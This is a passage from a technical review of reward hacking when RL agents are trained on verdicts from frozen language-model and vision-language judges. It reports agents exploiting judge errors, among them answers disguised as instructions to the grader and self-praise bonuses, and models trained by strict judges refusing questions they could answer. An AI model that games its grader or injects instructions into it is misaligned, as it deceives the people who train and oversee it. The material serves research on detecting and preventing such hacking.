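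Ratings need a larger table of error probabilities, called a confusion matrix, with one row for each true rating and one column for each rating the judge might give. Rating errors can also give a worse outcome a higher average reward than a better one, which cannot happen with yes-or-no verdicts while TPR exceeds FPR. Suppose a mediocre outcome always receives 5 out of 10, while an excellent one receives 10 in 40 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest. The excellent outcome then averages 4, so the agent learns to prefer the mediocre one. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) addresses errors that can change the best policy in this way, and extends the matrix to continuous rewards by dividing them into intervals.

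### Rewards from similarity scores

Some systems skip the verdict and measure how similar the agent's behaviour is to an instruction. One network turns the images of the behaviour into a list of numbers, $u$, and another does the same for the text, $v$. The reward is based on the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. This score is rarely zero for a failed attempt, so false positives are a particular risk.

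*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) studied the effect in three games where success is rare: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with traps and locked rooms; Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game; and a Minigrid task that requires visiting objects in a given order. The agent had a written walkthrough and received extra reward when its behaviour resembled the current instruction.

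One of the two reward models, Pixl2R, used only the current image as visual input. The other, ELLM-, compared the instruction with recent changes in the agent's observations. It is a simplified version of ELLM, which *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du et al., 2023) introduced. In ELLM, a language model suggests goals based on a description of the agent's situation, and the agent earns a reward for achieving one it has not achieved before. ELLM- replaces these suggestions with the fixed walkthrough. Huang and colleagues note that the original tests in Crafter used simplified observations and ready-made sequences of actions, and that in the unmodified game ELLM did no better than agents rewarded only for exploring.

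The researchers used image-text and video-text models fine-tuned on expert play as reward models, rather than prompted judges. These models could not reason about an instruction before scoring behaviour against it. They gave high scores to behaviour paired with a negated instruction ("do not do" the task), to steps in the wrong order and to half-finished tasks. A current vision-language model would probably make far fewer of these mistakes, so their frequency is weak evidence of how often prompted judges make them. The effect of false positives on the agents is more relevant, because agents receive the reward as a number from either kind of model.

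The table compares the agents' scores, which reflect how consistently they completed the sub-tasks. DEIR rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar observations, without using instructions. BiMI is the researchers' remedy.

| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
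| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Without the remedy, the similarity rewards were worse than exploration rewards in all three games, and worse than adding no reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

To find out which errors were responsible, the researchers built a perfect version of Pixl2R and added either false negatives or false positives. The false-negative version stopped rewarding a certain percentage of the sub-goals. The false-positive version rewarded every sub-goal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 for reaching each of certain places, which made up the same percentage of the map. Agents trained with the false positives did worse. The comparison is not quite even, because a map has many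 more places than sub-goals, so the same percentage produces more false positives than false negatives. The false rewards also stayed in the same places, so the agent could learn where to find them, which it could not do if the errors were truly random.

BiMI has two parts. It replaces the similarity score with a one-time reward for exceeding a high threshold $\hat{q}$, which the researchers set from examples of correct behaviour. It then reduces the reward for instructions that the model often marks as fulfilled:

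$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\,\text{score} \geq \hat{q}\,] - p(l),\; 0\big).$$

The term in square brackets is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, and $p(l)$ is the share of steps at which the model marked instruction $l$ as fulfilled under the previous policy. An instruction marked at 30 per cent of steps gives a reward of 0.7, and one marked at 1 per cent gives 0.99. Like the corrections above, this lowers the reward for indiscriminate approval, but it does not require knowing which approvals were wrong, so it also lowers the reward for correct behaviour that has become common.

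The remedy worked well in Minigrid and helped a little in Montezuma's Revenge, but lowered scores in Crafter. This may be because survival in Crafter involves repeating the same actions, and the formula penalises frequent success. Combining BiMI with DEIR gave the best results in Montezuma's Revenge by a wide margin. In Minigrid the combination was only one or two points better than DEIR alone, and in Crafter it was still much worse. Reducing false positives helped, but in two of the three games the instructions added little or nothing to exploration alone.

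### When repetition does not help

Random errors are tolerable because they average out. If the judge accepts a bad behaviour once, it will still reject it often enough over many episodes that the behaviour earns less than a good one. The errors of a frozen judge at temperature 0 do not average out, because if it wrongly accepts a behaviour once, it will accept that behaviour in every later episode that produces the same description.

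In the Ultimatum Game experiment, the agents trained for 10,000 steps on 50 saved verdicts, so each offer came up about 200 times. The judge's labelling accuracy was 0.91. If its errors had been independent each time an offer came up, 200 verdicts per offer would have been more than enough to average them out, and the agents should have come close to the perfect accuracy of those trained on the true reward. Instead they reached 0.90, almost the same as the judge, which suggests that they learned its mistakes along with its correct verdicts.

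Repetition also fails to reveal the errors. Wang, Liu and Li estimate error rates by collecting many rewards for the same state and action, treating the most frequent one as correct and counting the others as errors. A frozen judge gives the same reward every time, so its estimated error rate would be zero. Asking repeatedly at a higher temperature, as Lin and colleagues did with rankings, averages out only the part of the error that varies between answers.

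The noise model remains a reasonable approximation when the descriptions vary a lot. In the test with answer formats, Cai and colleagues let the text of each answer determine whether its reward was wrong, so identical answers received identical errors. But a language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so the errors varied almost as much as if they had been drawn independently for each answer. A long negotiation may produce similarly varied descriptions, but a small agent in a grid world produces the same few descriptions thousands of times. If the judge wrongly accepts one of them, the FPR for that behaviour is 1, even if the average over all failing behaviours is 0.02.

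## Systematic errors and what the agent learns from them

An error is systematic when it depends on what the agent does. The judge repeatedly overrates or underrates one kind of behaviour, and training makes that behaviour more or less common accordingly. Even if the judge scores almost everything an untrained agent does correctly, the agent can still learn to fail, because training can make a rare behaviour common if the judge overrates it.

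### A rare failure that the judge accepts

Suppose an agent's episodes are of three kinds, and the judge gives one verdict at the end of each.

| Behaviour | Share of the untrained agent's episodes | Share the judge accepts | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | 10% | 90% | 1 |
| Ordinary failure | 89.5% | 5% | 0 |
| Rare failure | 0.5% | 98% | 0 |

(The acceptance rates lie between 0 and 100 per cent because descriptions of the same kind of behaviour vary.)

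At the start, the judge's labelling accuracy is

$$0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.895 \times 0.95 + 0.005 \times 0.02 \approx 0.94.$$

The judge accepts 90 per cent of successes and 5.5 per cent of all failures, so $J$, the difference between the two rates, is about 0.84. It would be a good judge if its errors were only noise. But it accepts one rare kind of failure 98 per cent of the time, so a policy that always fails in this way earns an average reward of 0.98, while the intended behaviour earns 0.90. The policy with the highest proxy reward therefore never meets the objective, and the judge is correct on only 2 per cent of that policy's episodes.

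A test on the untrained agent's behaviour would probably miss the problem. A sample of 200 episodes has a 37 per cent chance of containing no rare failures, and rejecting every rare failure would raise the judge's accuracy by only half a percentage point.

The next table shows how training could go under a simple learning rule. In each round, the rule multiplies the probability of each behaviour by $e^{0.1q}$, where $q$ is the share the judge accepts, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

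| Round | Intended behaviour | Rare failure | Average proxy reward | Labelling accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.14 | 94% |
| 20 | 37% | 2% | 0.39 | 91% |
| 80 | 91% | 9% | 0.90 | 82% |
| 200 | 80% | 20% | 0.92 | 73% |
| 400 | 45% | 55% | 0.94 | 42% |
| 800 | 3% | 97% | 0.98 | 5% |

For the first 80 rounds, training works well because the judge easily distinguishes the intended behaviour from an ordinary failure. Once the ordinary failures are gone, only the difference between 0.98 and 0.90 still affects training, and it slowly shifts the agent towards the rare failure. The proxy reward rises throughout, so someone watching only the reward would see steady progress.

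Not every algorithm would learn to prefer the rare failure, even though it earns more reward. In the plain policy-gradient learning that Alice uses, the average change in a behaviour's score is proportional to $p(q - \bar{q})$, where $p$ is the behaviour's current probability, $q$ is its average reward, and $\bar{q}$ is the average reward across all behaviours. At the start, this is $0.1 \times 0.76 = 0.076$ for the intended behaviour and $0.005 \times 0.84 = 0.0042$ for the rare failure. The intended behaviour's score therefore rises 18 times as fast, and the agent may settle on that behaviour before it has tried the rare failure often. A flawed reward can thus train a good agent if training ends early enough or the agent seldom explores.

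Gumbsch and colleagues tested a frozen judge on a task in which the robot puts a can in its place. The judge accepted every completed attempt in the demonstrations, but also 26.1 per cent of clips in which the task was unfinished. After they optimised its instruction, it accepted none of the unfinished clips and only 68.8 per cent of the completed ones. $J$ fell from 0.74 to 0.69, yet the agents trained with the new instruction did better. This may be partly because false positives do more harm than false negatives when success is rare, even if they are random. These false positives were also systematic, typically occurring when the robot had picked up the object, which is much easier to learn than the whole task.

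The rates come from the same three demonstrations used to optimise the instruction, so the judge probably made some mistakes on new behaviour. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the optimised instruction raised the success rate by 20 percentage points after about 100 episodes.

### The guarantee under a uniform error bound

A simple guarantee exists if the judge's error is small for every behaviour. Let $e$ be the largest difference between a behaviour's average verdict and its true reward. Write $J^*(\pi)$ for the average true reward of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. If $\hat{\pi}$ is the best policy under the proxy and $\pi^*$ the best under the true reward, then

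$$J^*(\hat{\pi}) \;\geq\; \hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) - e \;\geq\; \hat{J}(\pi^*) - e \;\geq\; J^*(\pi^*) - 2e.$$

The first and last steps follow from the error bound, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher proxy reward than $\hat{\pi}$. Training on the judge's verdicts therefore reduces the true reward by at most $2e$ per episode.

Without the rare failure, the largest error $e$ in the example is 0.1, so the agent could lose at most 0.2. With it, $e$ is 0.98 and the bound rises to 1.96, which rules out nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound depends on the worst error, however rare, while labelling accuracy is an average that rare errors barely affect.

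The bound is even less useful for single descriptions, because a frozen judge is either always right or always wrong about each one. If the judge wrongly accepts one description that the agent can produce at will, then $e = 1$. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) likewise found in *Correlated Proxies* that uniform bounds do not fit many realistic cases of reward hacking, because the proxy can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some states.

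*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proves a version that uses the average error on a set of test behaviour. If $K$ is the largest factor by which either of the two best policies produces some behaviour more often than the test set contains it, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2K}{1-\gamma} \times \text{average error}.$$

With one verdict per episode, the division by $1-\gamma$ drops out. In the example, the average error is about 0.06, but the best proxy policy produces the rare failure 200 times as often as the untrained agent. The bound is therefore $2 \times 200 \times 0.06 = 24$, which is again too large to be informative. A test set with many examples of the rare failure would have a smaller $K$, but its average error would be much higher, so the tester would notice the problem.

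The same paper demonstrates the danger with a small agent that has to move around a wall to a goal. Its Mirage reward equals the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On the paths of an agent that moved at random, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, about half that of a reward learned from correct labels (0.036). On an expert's paths, it was almost zero. But agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for the learned reward and −5.2 for the true one. A mixture of random and expert movement reached the spot often enough to raise the measured distance to 0.397.

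### Over-optimisation before language-model judges

Researchers met this problem with learned and hand-written rewards before they used frozen judges. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to play nine games using a reward model fitted to comparisons of short clips. The agents beat pure imitation in seven games, but the researchers also reported reward hacking. The reward model kept receiving new comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour, which could correct its errors. A frozen judge with a fixed prompt can't be corrected this way.

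*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how the true reward changes as a language model's policy moves away from its starting point during training, using one large reward model as the true reward and smaller ones as proxies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the true reward first rose in proportion to $\sqrt{D}$ and then stalled or fell, where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy is from the original. The intended column in the training table above follows a similar path. It peaks at a divergence of about 2.2, and by round 800 the divergence is 5.1.

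Aouad and colleagues found in their experiments that the achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$ or of $D$, whichever was smaller, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only slightly more optimisation. Their formula does not apply directly to a frozen judge, because its knowledge of the task does not come from comparisons collected for that task.

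The effect does not depend on language. Karwowski and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that in a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect proxy beyond a critical point lowers the true reward. They propose an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. In the example, the critical point comes at about round 81.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain that designers choose such proxies because they usually correlate with the true reward on the behaviour the designer has in mind, which the paper calls the base policy. Optimisation then leads to behaviour where the correlation no longer holds. The three-behaviour judge fits this description, since its acceptance rates correlate at 0.97 with the true reward on the untrained agent's episodes. The table shows the true rewards of agents in Laidlaw and colleagues' four environments without language.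 Higher values are better.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Proxy with a penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

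In the traffic task, the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars, while the true reward depended on commuting time. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left everyone on the ramps waiting. In the tomato task, the robot gained proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which made all the plants look watered. A judge that sees only the robot's camera feed could also wrongly conclude that the plants were watered.

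The penalty in the table discourages states and actions that are rare under the base policy. The agent maximises

$$\hat{J}(\pi) - \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, $r$ is its correlation with the true reward, and $\chi^2$ measures how much more often the new policy visits certain states and actions. In the three-behaviour example, $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is about 0.066. A policy that always performs a behaviour with an initial share $p$ has $\chi^2 = 1/p - 1$, so the penalised reward is $0.90 - 0.066 \times 3 \approx 0.70$ for the intended behaviour and $0.98 - 0.066 \times 14.1 \approx 0.05$ for the rare failure. The penalty reverses their order.

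Laidlaw and colleagues picked the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a user without a true reward could not do. The method also needs a base policy worth staying close to. Alice has one because she first imitates people, but for an agent that starts with random actions, the penalty would also discourage the intended behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

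Agents can improve even when their visual judge is imperfect. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes agents trained only on a vision-language model's reward. The true reward rose along with the proxy, although a gap remained, and the researchers saw no reward hacking within their training budget. Longer training might have changed that result, since an observer who stopped the three-behaviour example at round 80 would also have seen no reward hacking.

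### Which flaw a policy finds first

Knowing that a judge accepts some bad behaviours does not tell a designer which of them the agent will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted this from what they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the policy produces the behaviour} \times \text{how often the judge accepts it}.$$

Researchers trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A frozen language model compared each answer with a reference solution, and its verdict was the only reward. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer, including answers without content, bare claims of being correct and text disguised as an instruction to the frozen model.

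On its own, the model wrote such answers in only 19 of 174,760 samples. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned it on data that contained each kind at a rate of 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent, and changed the rates between runs. Before reinforcement learning began, they measured both factors of the exposure and recorded their product. They counted an exploit once its share of the test answers had risen by more than 5 percentage points in two successive checks.

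The 36 main runs used seven different judges, and exploitation occurred in 12 of the runs. In all 12, the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw had the highest false positive rate in only six of the 12 and was the one the model produced most often in only two. In six further runs, the researchers planted two flaws, chosen so that ranking them by exposure gave a different order from ranking them by one of its factors. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw would be exploited in all six.

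The timing was also consistent with this. Each exploited flaw had led to between 234 and 804 rewarded answers before the exploit became established, and doubling the agent's exposure to a flaw roughly halved the time this took.

Two judges in the study show why overall accuracy is a poor guide to how easily a judge can be exploited. One, a fine-tuned version of the other, was more accurate (97.9 per cent compared with 93.3), but it accepted two of the worthless answers on more than 60 per cent of problems. The original judge accepted them on 13 and 37 per cent. On hard problems, the agent learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. Ordinary accuracy tests contain few worthless answers of this kind, so the difference barely affects their results.

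Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Training used GRPO with groups of eight answers, and on a hard problem the exploit may be the only answer in its group that earns a reward. An accepted exploit therefore influenced the model about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones, where correct answers also earned rewards.

Exposure can overrate a common failure. In the three-behaviour example, the ordinary failure has an exposure of $0.895 \times 0.05 \approx 0.045$, nine times that of the rare failure, yet it disappears in training because the judge accepts it less often than the agent's average behaviour. Lyu and colleagues saw something similar after they blocked one flaw by rule and recorded a new prediction. The judge accepted the predicted flaw 30 per cent of the time and the model's ordinary answers 26 per cent of the time, so the flaw gained almost nothing and a different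 one won. They propose a second score, which replaces the false positive rate with its excess over the average acceptance rate. This score also ranked every winner first in the main runs and the two-flaw runs.

Exposure at the start predicts only the first exploit. In several runs a second flaw later replaced the first, and in each case the judge accepted the second more often. By then most answers contained the first exploit, so the average reward was high and only a flaw with an even higher acceptance rate could still become more common. The rare failure in the example overtakes the intended behaviour for the same reason.

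The evidence comes from one small model, 300 training steps and flaws the researchers already knew about. In the main runs, planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. The study shows convincingly that both factors matter, but it does not show how often exploitation would occur without the planted answers.

### Blind spots that the agent inherits

A judge can also harm training by rejecting good behaviour, which gives the agent nothing to exploit. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs, mainly with two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions or said that they did not know. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an admission of ignorance 0.5, so a model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong.

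Models trained with lenient judges learned to answer everything, so the researchers made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35 per cent of the untrained model's answers. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model answered correctly. One judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers because its threshold was 98 per cent, not because it rated them as wrong. It gave one of them a 96 per cent chance of being right.

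On questions that had not appeared in training, the trained model refused to name 98 per cent of the former capitals it had known, but it still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers prevented it from saying it did not know, it gave the right answer for 94 per cent of the capitals it had refused, so training had made it less willing to answer without removing its knowledge.

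To check the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only the 12 in question.

| Correct answers rejected, of 12 | Former capitals refused on new questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 12 | 97% |

Four verdicts among 750 questions were enough to make a trained model lose most of its answers in a category. The trained models also treated categories more differently than their judges did. One judge rejected 84 per cent of correct answers about former states and 46 per cent of those about present-day states, while the model trained on its verdicts refused 89 per cent in the first group and 5 per cent in the second.

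The model has learned correctly from its rewards that answering such questions does not increase its reward. This is not reward hacking, because the model gains no unearned reward. Ordinary monitoring would miss the loss, because the model refused about as many questions that it could answer as did models whose judge rejected answers at random, though it refused different ones.

A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges rejected the same answers. The majority still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12, and the two models lost 85 and 95 per cent of the category. If five judges were each wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the majority would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Yue and Vance cite earlier evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes.

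Errors about single answers, by contrast, did not carry over to new questions. One artificial judge used a fixed but arbitrary code that gave each wrong answer a 35 per cent chance of being accepted. After the model was trained with this judge, the judge accepted about 84 per cent of the model's wrong answers on the training questions but only about 35 per cent on new ones, the same as by chance. The model had memorised which wrong answers the judge accepted. An error spreads to new cases when the agent can recognise what the affected cases have in common.

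### What carries over to a small agent

Neither study trained an agent like Alice, so their numbers do not apply to Alice. The reasoning about exposure still applies because it does not depend on language. An algorithm that learns from the agent's own experience can reinforce a behaviour only if the agent produces it and the judge rewards it.

How often the behaviour first appears, however, depends on where training starts. A language model starts with habits from its earlier training, which a designer can measure by sampling, whereas an agent trained from scratch starts with random actions. If the agent chooses evenly among five moves, as in the negotiation task, it will find a flaw that requires one particular sequence of four moves once in 625 attempts on average, and one that requires ten particular moves about once in ten million. Early in training, it is therefore much more likely to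 find short, clumsy exploits than long ones.

This protection weakens as the agent learns. A robot that moves at random almost never lifts a nut, but once it can grip one, lifting becomes common, and a judge that wrongly labels lifting as success can then reward it often. Measuring exposure only at the start would miss this flaw. A small agent's abilities change far more during training than a pretrained model's, so designers would have to measure its exposure repeatedly.

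Small agents also tend to train for longer. If Alice needed about 500 accepted exploits before learning one, which is in the range Lyu and colleagues observed, a run of 250 negotiations would be too short. A run of a million episodes would reach 500 at an exposure of 0.0005, about a fifteenth of the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in their main runs. Nobody has measured how many accepted exploits small agents need.

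The reward also affects exploration, because it influences where the agent goes next. *FuRL* (2024) points out that inaccurate rewards from a vision-language model can hinder exploration. An agent that finds a wrongly rewarded behaviour early may stop looking for the right one. Continuing to take random actions can help it escape that behaviour, but also helps it find flaws in the reward.

A small agent cannot reproduce many of the flaws that Lyu and colleagues planted. Alice cannot address the judge or claim that she was stubborn, because she chooses coded moves and a fixed parser writes the description. She can mislead the judge only by behaving in a way whose description looks right. The danger returns if the description includes free text from the environment, such as a sign that the agent can show to the camera.

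The finding about hard problems should partly carry over. Alice's algorithm subtracts the average reward without the rescaling that GRPO adds. An accepted exploit gets a credit of 0.8 if the judge accepts 20 per cent of her negotiations, and 0.36 if it accepts 64 per cent, so the exploit still counts about twice as much in the hard task. An agent that starts from scratch rarely succeeds, so it almost always begins with a low acceptance rate.

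Blind spots depend on what the agent can distinguish. The language models could generalise from 12 questions to a whole category because they already knew what a former state was. A small network has no such knowledge and generalises over features of its input. Suppose the judge's examples include no negotiations that end without a deal, and it doubts stubborn negotiations that end that way. Alice can tell when a breakdown is near, so she could learn to hold firm until the last moment and then give in. If the judge's doubts depended on something absent from her input, she could not adapt to it, so the errors would act more like noise.

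The language models also had a safe alternative, since admitting ignorance always earned half a point, but many agents have no such option. If the judge rejects everything such an agent does in some situation, every action earns the same reward, so the agent learns neither to perform the intended behaviour nor to avoid it.

The jury's failure concerns the judges rather than the trained model, so it is the part of Yue and Vance's study most likely to apply directly here. Tian and colleagues provide a small example from robotics, in which three visual judges all gave high rewards when the robot knocked the lid into the bowl. But Yue and Vance tested juries only on trivia, and judges might disagree more about negotiations or videos.

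### Known biases when the behaviour is not prose

Language models show several biases when they are used as judges. The best known, which Lianmin Zheng and colleagues described in a 2023 study of chatbot evaluation, are favouring an answer because of its position, favouring longer answers, and favouring answers that the judge itself wrote. All three come from studies of written answers, so when the agent's behaviour is not text, each can affect the reward only if something in the setup triggers it.

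Order bias can affect what the agent learns whenever the judge compares two behaviours, whether they are presented as text, numbers or images. Suppose the judge picks the first of two negotiations in 20 per cent of cases regardless of quality, and is right in the rest. If the program lists them in random order, the judge is right 90 per cent of the time and the bias acts as noise. If the program always puts the newer behaviour second, the bias counts against every change in the agent's behaviour, including improvements. Asking in both orders and keeping only consistent answers removes most of the effect but doubles the number of calls. A judge that assesses one behaviour at a time avoids this bias, though the order of the examples in its prompt can still affect it.

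Length bias depends on how the negotiation is described to the judge. A full log grows with each move, and Alice controls how long a negotiation lasts, so a judge that favours long texts could teach her to drag it out. Yue and Vance found that the effects of rewarding an answer's form generalize easily. When a grader favoured long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. No study in this field seems to have measured length bias, and it would be hard to isolate for some objectives, since a stubborn negotiator who repeats her demand also produces a longer log. Descriptions of constant length, such as a few summary statistics or a fixed number of video frames, prevent this bias.

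Self-preference is the least likely to matter. No language model wrote Alice's moves, and a parser with fixed templates describes every negotiation in the same style. A judge might favour video descriptions written by a vision-language model of the same family, but that model describes both good and bad behaviour, so the preference should raise all rewards by a similar amount. It could distort the reward if people wrote some descriptions and the model wrote others, as when a judge compares an agent's attempt with a demonstration described by a person.

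For agents that do not produce text, the judge's mistakes about the task probably matter more than these stylistic biases. If the judge mistakes a lifted nut for an assembled one, for example, the agent can earn reward by lifting the nut without assembling it.

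## Testing the judge before and during training

A designer can check whether a judge is fit to train on by labeling some of the agent's episodes by hand and comparing these labels with the judge's verdicts. False acceptances need the closest attention because the agent can learn to produce them.

### How many episodes to label

Suppose a user labels $n$ failed episodes and the judge accepted none of them. If its FPR is $q$, the chance of this result is $(1-q)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $q$ at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

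$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that the FPR is below 1 per cent, the user therefore needs about 300 failures with no false acceptances. A single false acceptance raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so the user then needs about 470 failures.

An FPR of 1 per cent may still be too high. If the agent succeeds in 2 per cent of its episodes and the TPR is 0.9, the judge accepts 18 successes and 9.8 failures per 1,000 episodes. Its precision is $18/27.8$, or about 65 per cent, so more than a third of the rewards go to failures. A precision of 90 per cent would require an FPR of about 0.2 per cent, and demonstrating an FPR that low would require almost 1,500 failures.

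Labelling only the episodes the judge accepts finds these errors faster. In 10,000 such episodes, the judge accepts 278, 98 of them wrongly. Labelling those 278 finds all 98 errors, whereas labelling 278 random episodes would find about three. Nearly all of the 10,000 episodes are failures, so dividing 98 by 10,000 also gives a good estimate of the FPR.

Accepted episodes don't include the successes that the judge rejected, and only about one in 490 rejected episodes is a success here. Demonstrations are therefore a better source of successes for measuring the TPR.

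Demonstrations can also supply examples of failure. Gumbsch and colleagues cut each demonstration after every step, which turns a 200-step recording into 200 labelled clips once a person has marked when the task is complete. But neighbouring clips are almost identical, so the $3/n$ rule does not apply to them. The failure clips also show only a competent robot that has not finished yet, not one that makes a mistake such as knocking the lid into the bowl.

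### Why the test has to be repeated

The $3/n$ limit applies only to the policy that produced the sample. Suppose the judge in the earlier example with three kinds of behaviour never accepts an ordinary failure. Its FPR on the untrained agent is then about 0.5 per cent, so it would pass the 300-failure test about one time in five. The conclusion that its FPR is below 1 per cent would be correct at first, but would become false once training made the rare failure common.

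A result in *VLAW* also suggests that data from the current policy matter. *VLAW* fine-tunes a video model to predict what happens when a robot carries out a series of movements. When trained only on expert demonstrations, the model predicted success in 11 of 20 interactions that had failed in reality, compared with 1 of 20 after training on the robot's own attempts as well. This model predicts outcomes rather than judging them, but a judge tested only on expert behaviour could similarly look reliable even if it mistook failures for successes.

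A designer can therefore audit the judge at regular intervals, using recent episodes from the current policy. Most of the labels should go to highly rewarded episodes, with a smaller random sample from the rest, and the person labelling should not see the judge's verdicts. To estimate the agent's true success rate from this uneven sample, the designer has to weight the two groups:

$$\hat{p} = a\,P + (1-a)\,m.$$

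Here $a$ is the share of all recent episodes that the judge accepted, $P$ is the share of labelled accepted episodes that succeeded, and $m$ is the share of labelled rejected episodes that succeeded. If $a = 0.6$, $P = 0.7$ and $m = 0.05$, the average proxy reward is 0.60, but the estimated success rate is 0.44.

A slower language model with access to the environment can help with the labelling. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that only read a record of a computer agent's work with judges that could also inspect the result, for instance by querying a database. This access raised the F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

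These scores are less impressive than they look. On a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, which parts of the benchmark approximate, a judge that accepts every episode scores 67. Balanced sets also inflate a judge's precision. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, precision is 80 per cent on such a set but 7.5 per cent when only 2 per cent of episodes succeed. A judge this accurate could select episodes for a person to check but could not replace that person.

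When an audit finds a mistake, the designer needs to know whether the judge misread the behaviour or applied the wrong standard. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored a robot 2 out of 5 even though it had successfully pulled a drawer open. To check whether the model had hallucinated key events, they asked it to describe the video in detail. If the description is wrong, more frames or a different camera angle may help more than a new definition of success.

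### Signs of trouble

The clearest warning sign is a proxy reward that rises while the audited success rate stalls or falls. In the three-behaviour example, the success rate falls from 91 to 80 per cent between rounds 80 and 200. With 100 random labels at each point, this fall would be just over twice its standard error, so a smaller audit would probably miss it.

A success rate can fall even when the agent isn't exploiting the judge. In Gumbsch and colleagues' work, the success rate of simulated robots declined slightly after its peak even with correct rewards, probably because training was unstable. If precision, the share of accepted episodes that succeed, falls as well, the agent is probably exploiting the judge.

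Averages can also hide the loss of a whole category of behaviour, as when Yue and Vance's models stopped naming former capitals while their overall refusal rate looked normal. An audit should therefore report results by category, such as negotiations that end with and without a deal. This requires more labels, because 300 failures spread evenly over ten categories leave only 30 in each. Even if the judge accepts none of the 30 failures in a category, its FPR there could be about 10 per cent.

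### Reproducing and detecting reward hacking

An audit can compare the judge with a person, but it cannot divide the judge's score into its parts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon,$$

where $B$ is the judge's bias towards certain features and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias term but not the average true reward.

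To observe this, they built a judge with a known bias. One frozen language model scored each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second checked for a particular feature and added 0.5 if it was present. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on the total and recorded the two parts separately. The rubric score stands in for the true reward, although it also comes from a language model and may have its own biases.

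In each run, the bonus rewarded certain words, polite closing phrases, self-praise or a fixed format. The researchers tested each feature on instruction following and on medical questions, and reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They counted hacking as having begun once the total score had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common in top-scoring answers. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin earlier for features that already accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. On a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

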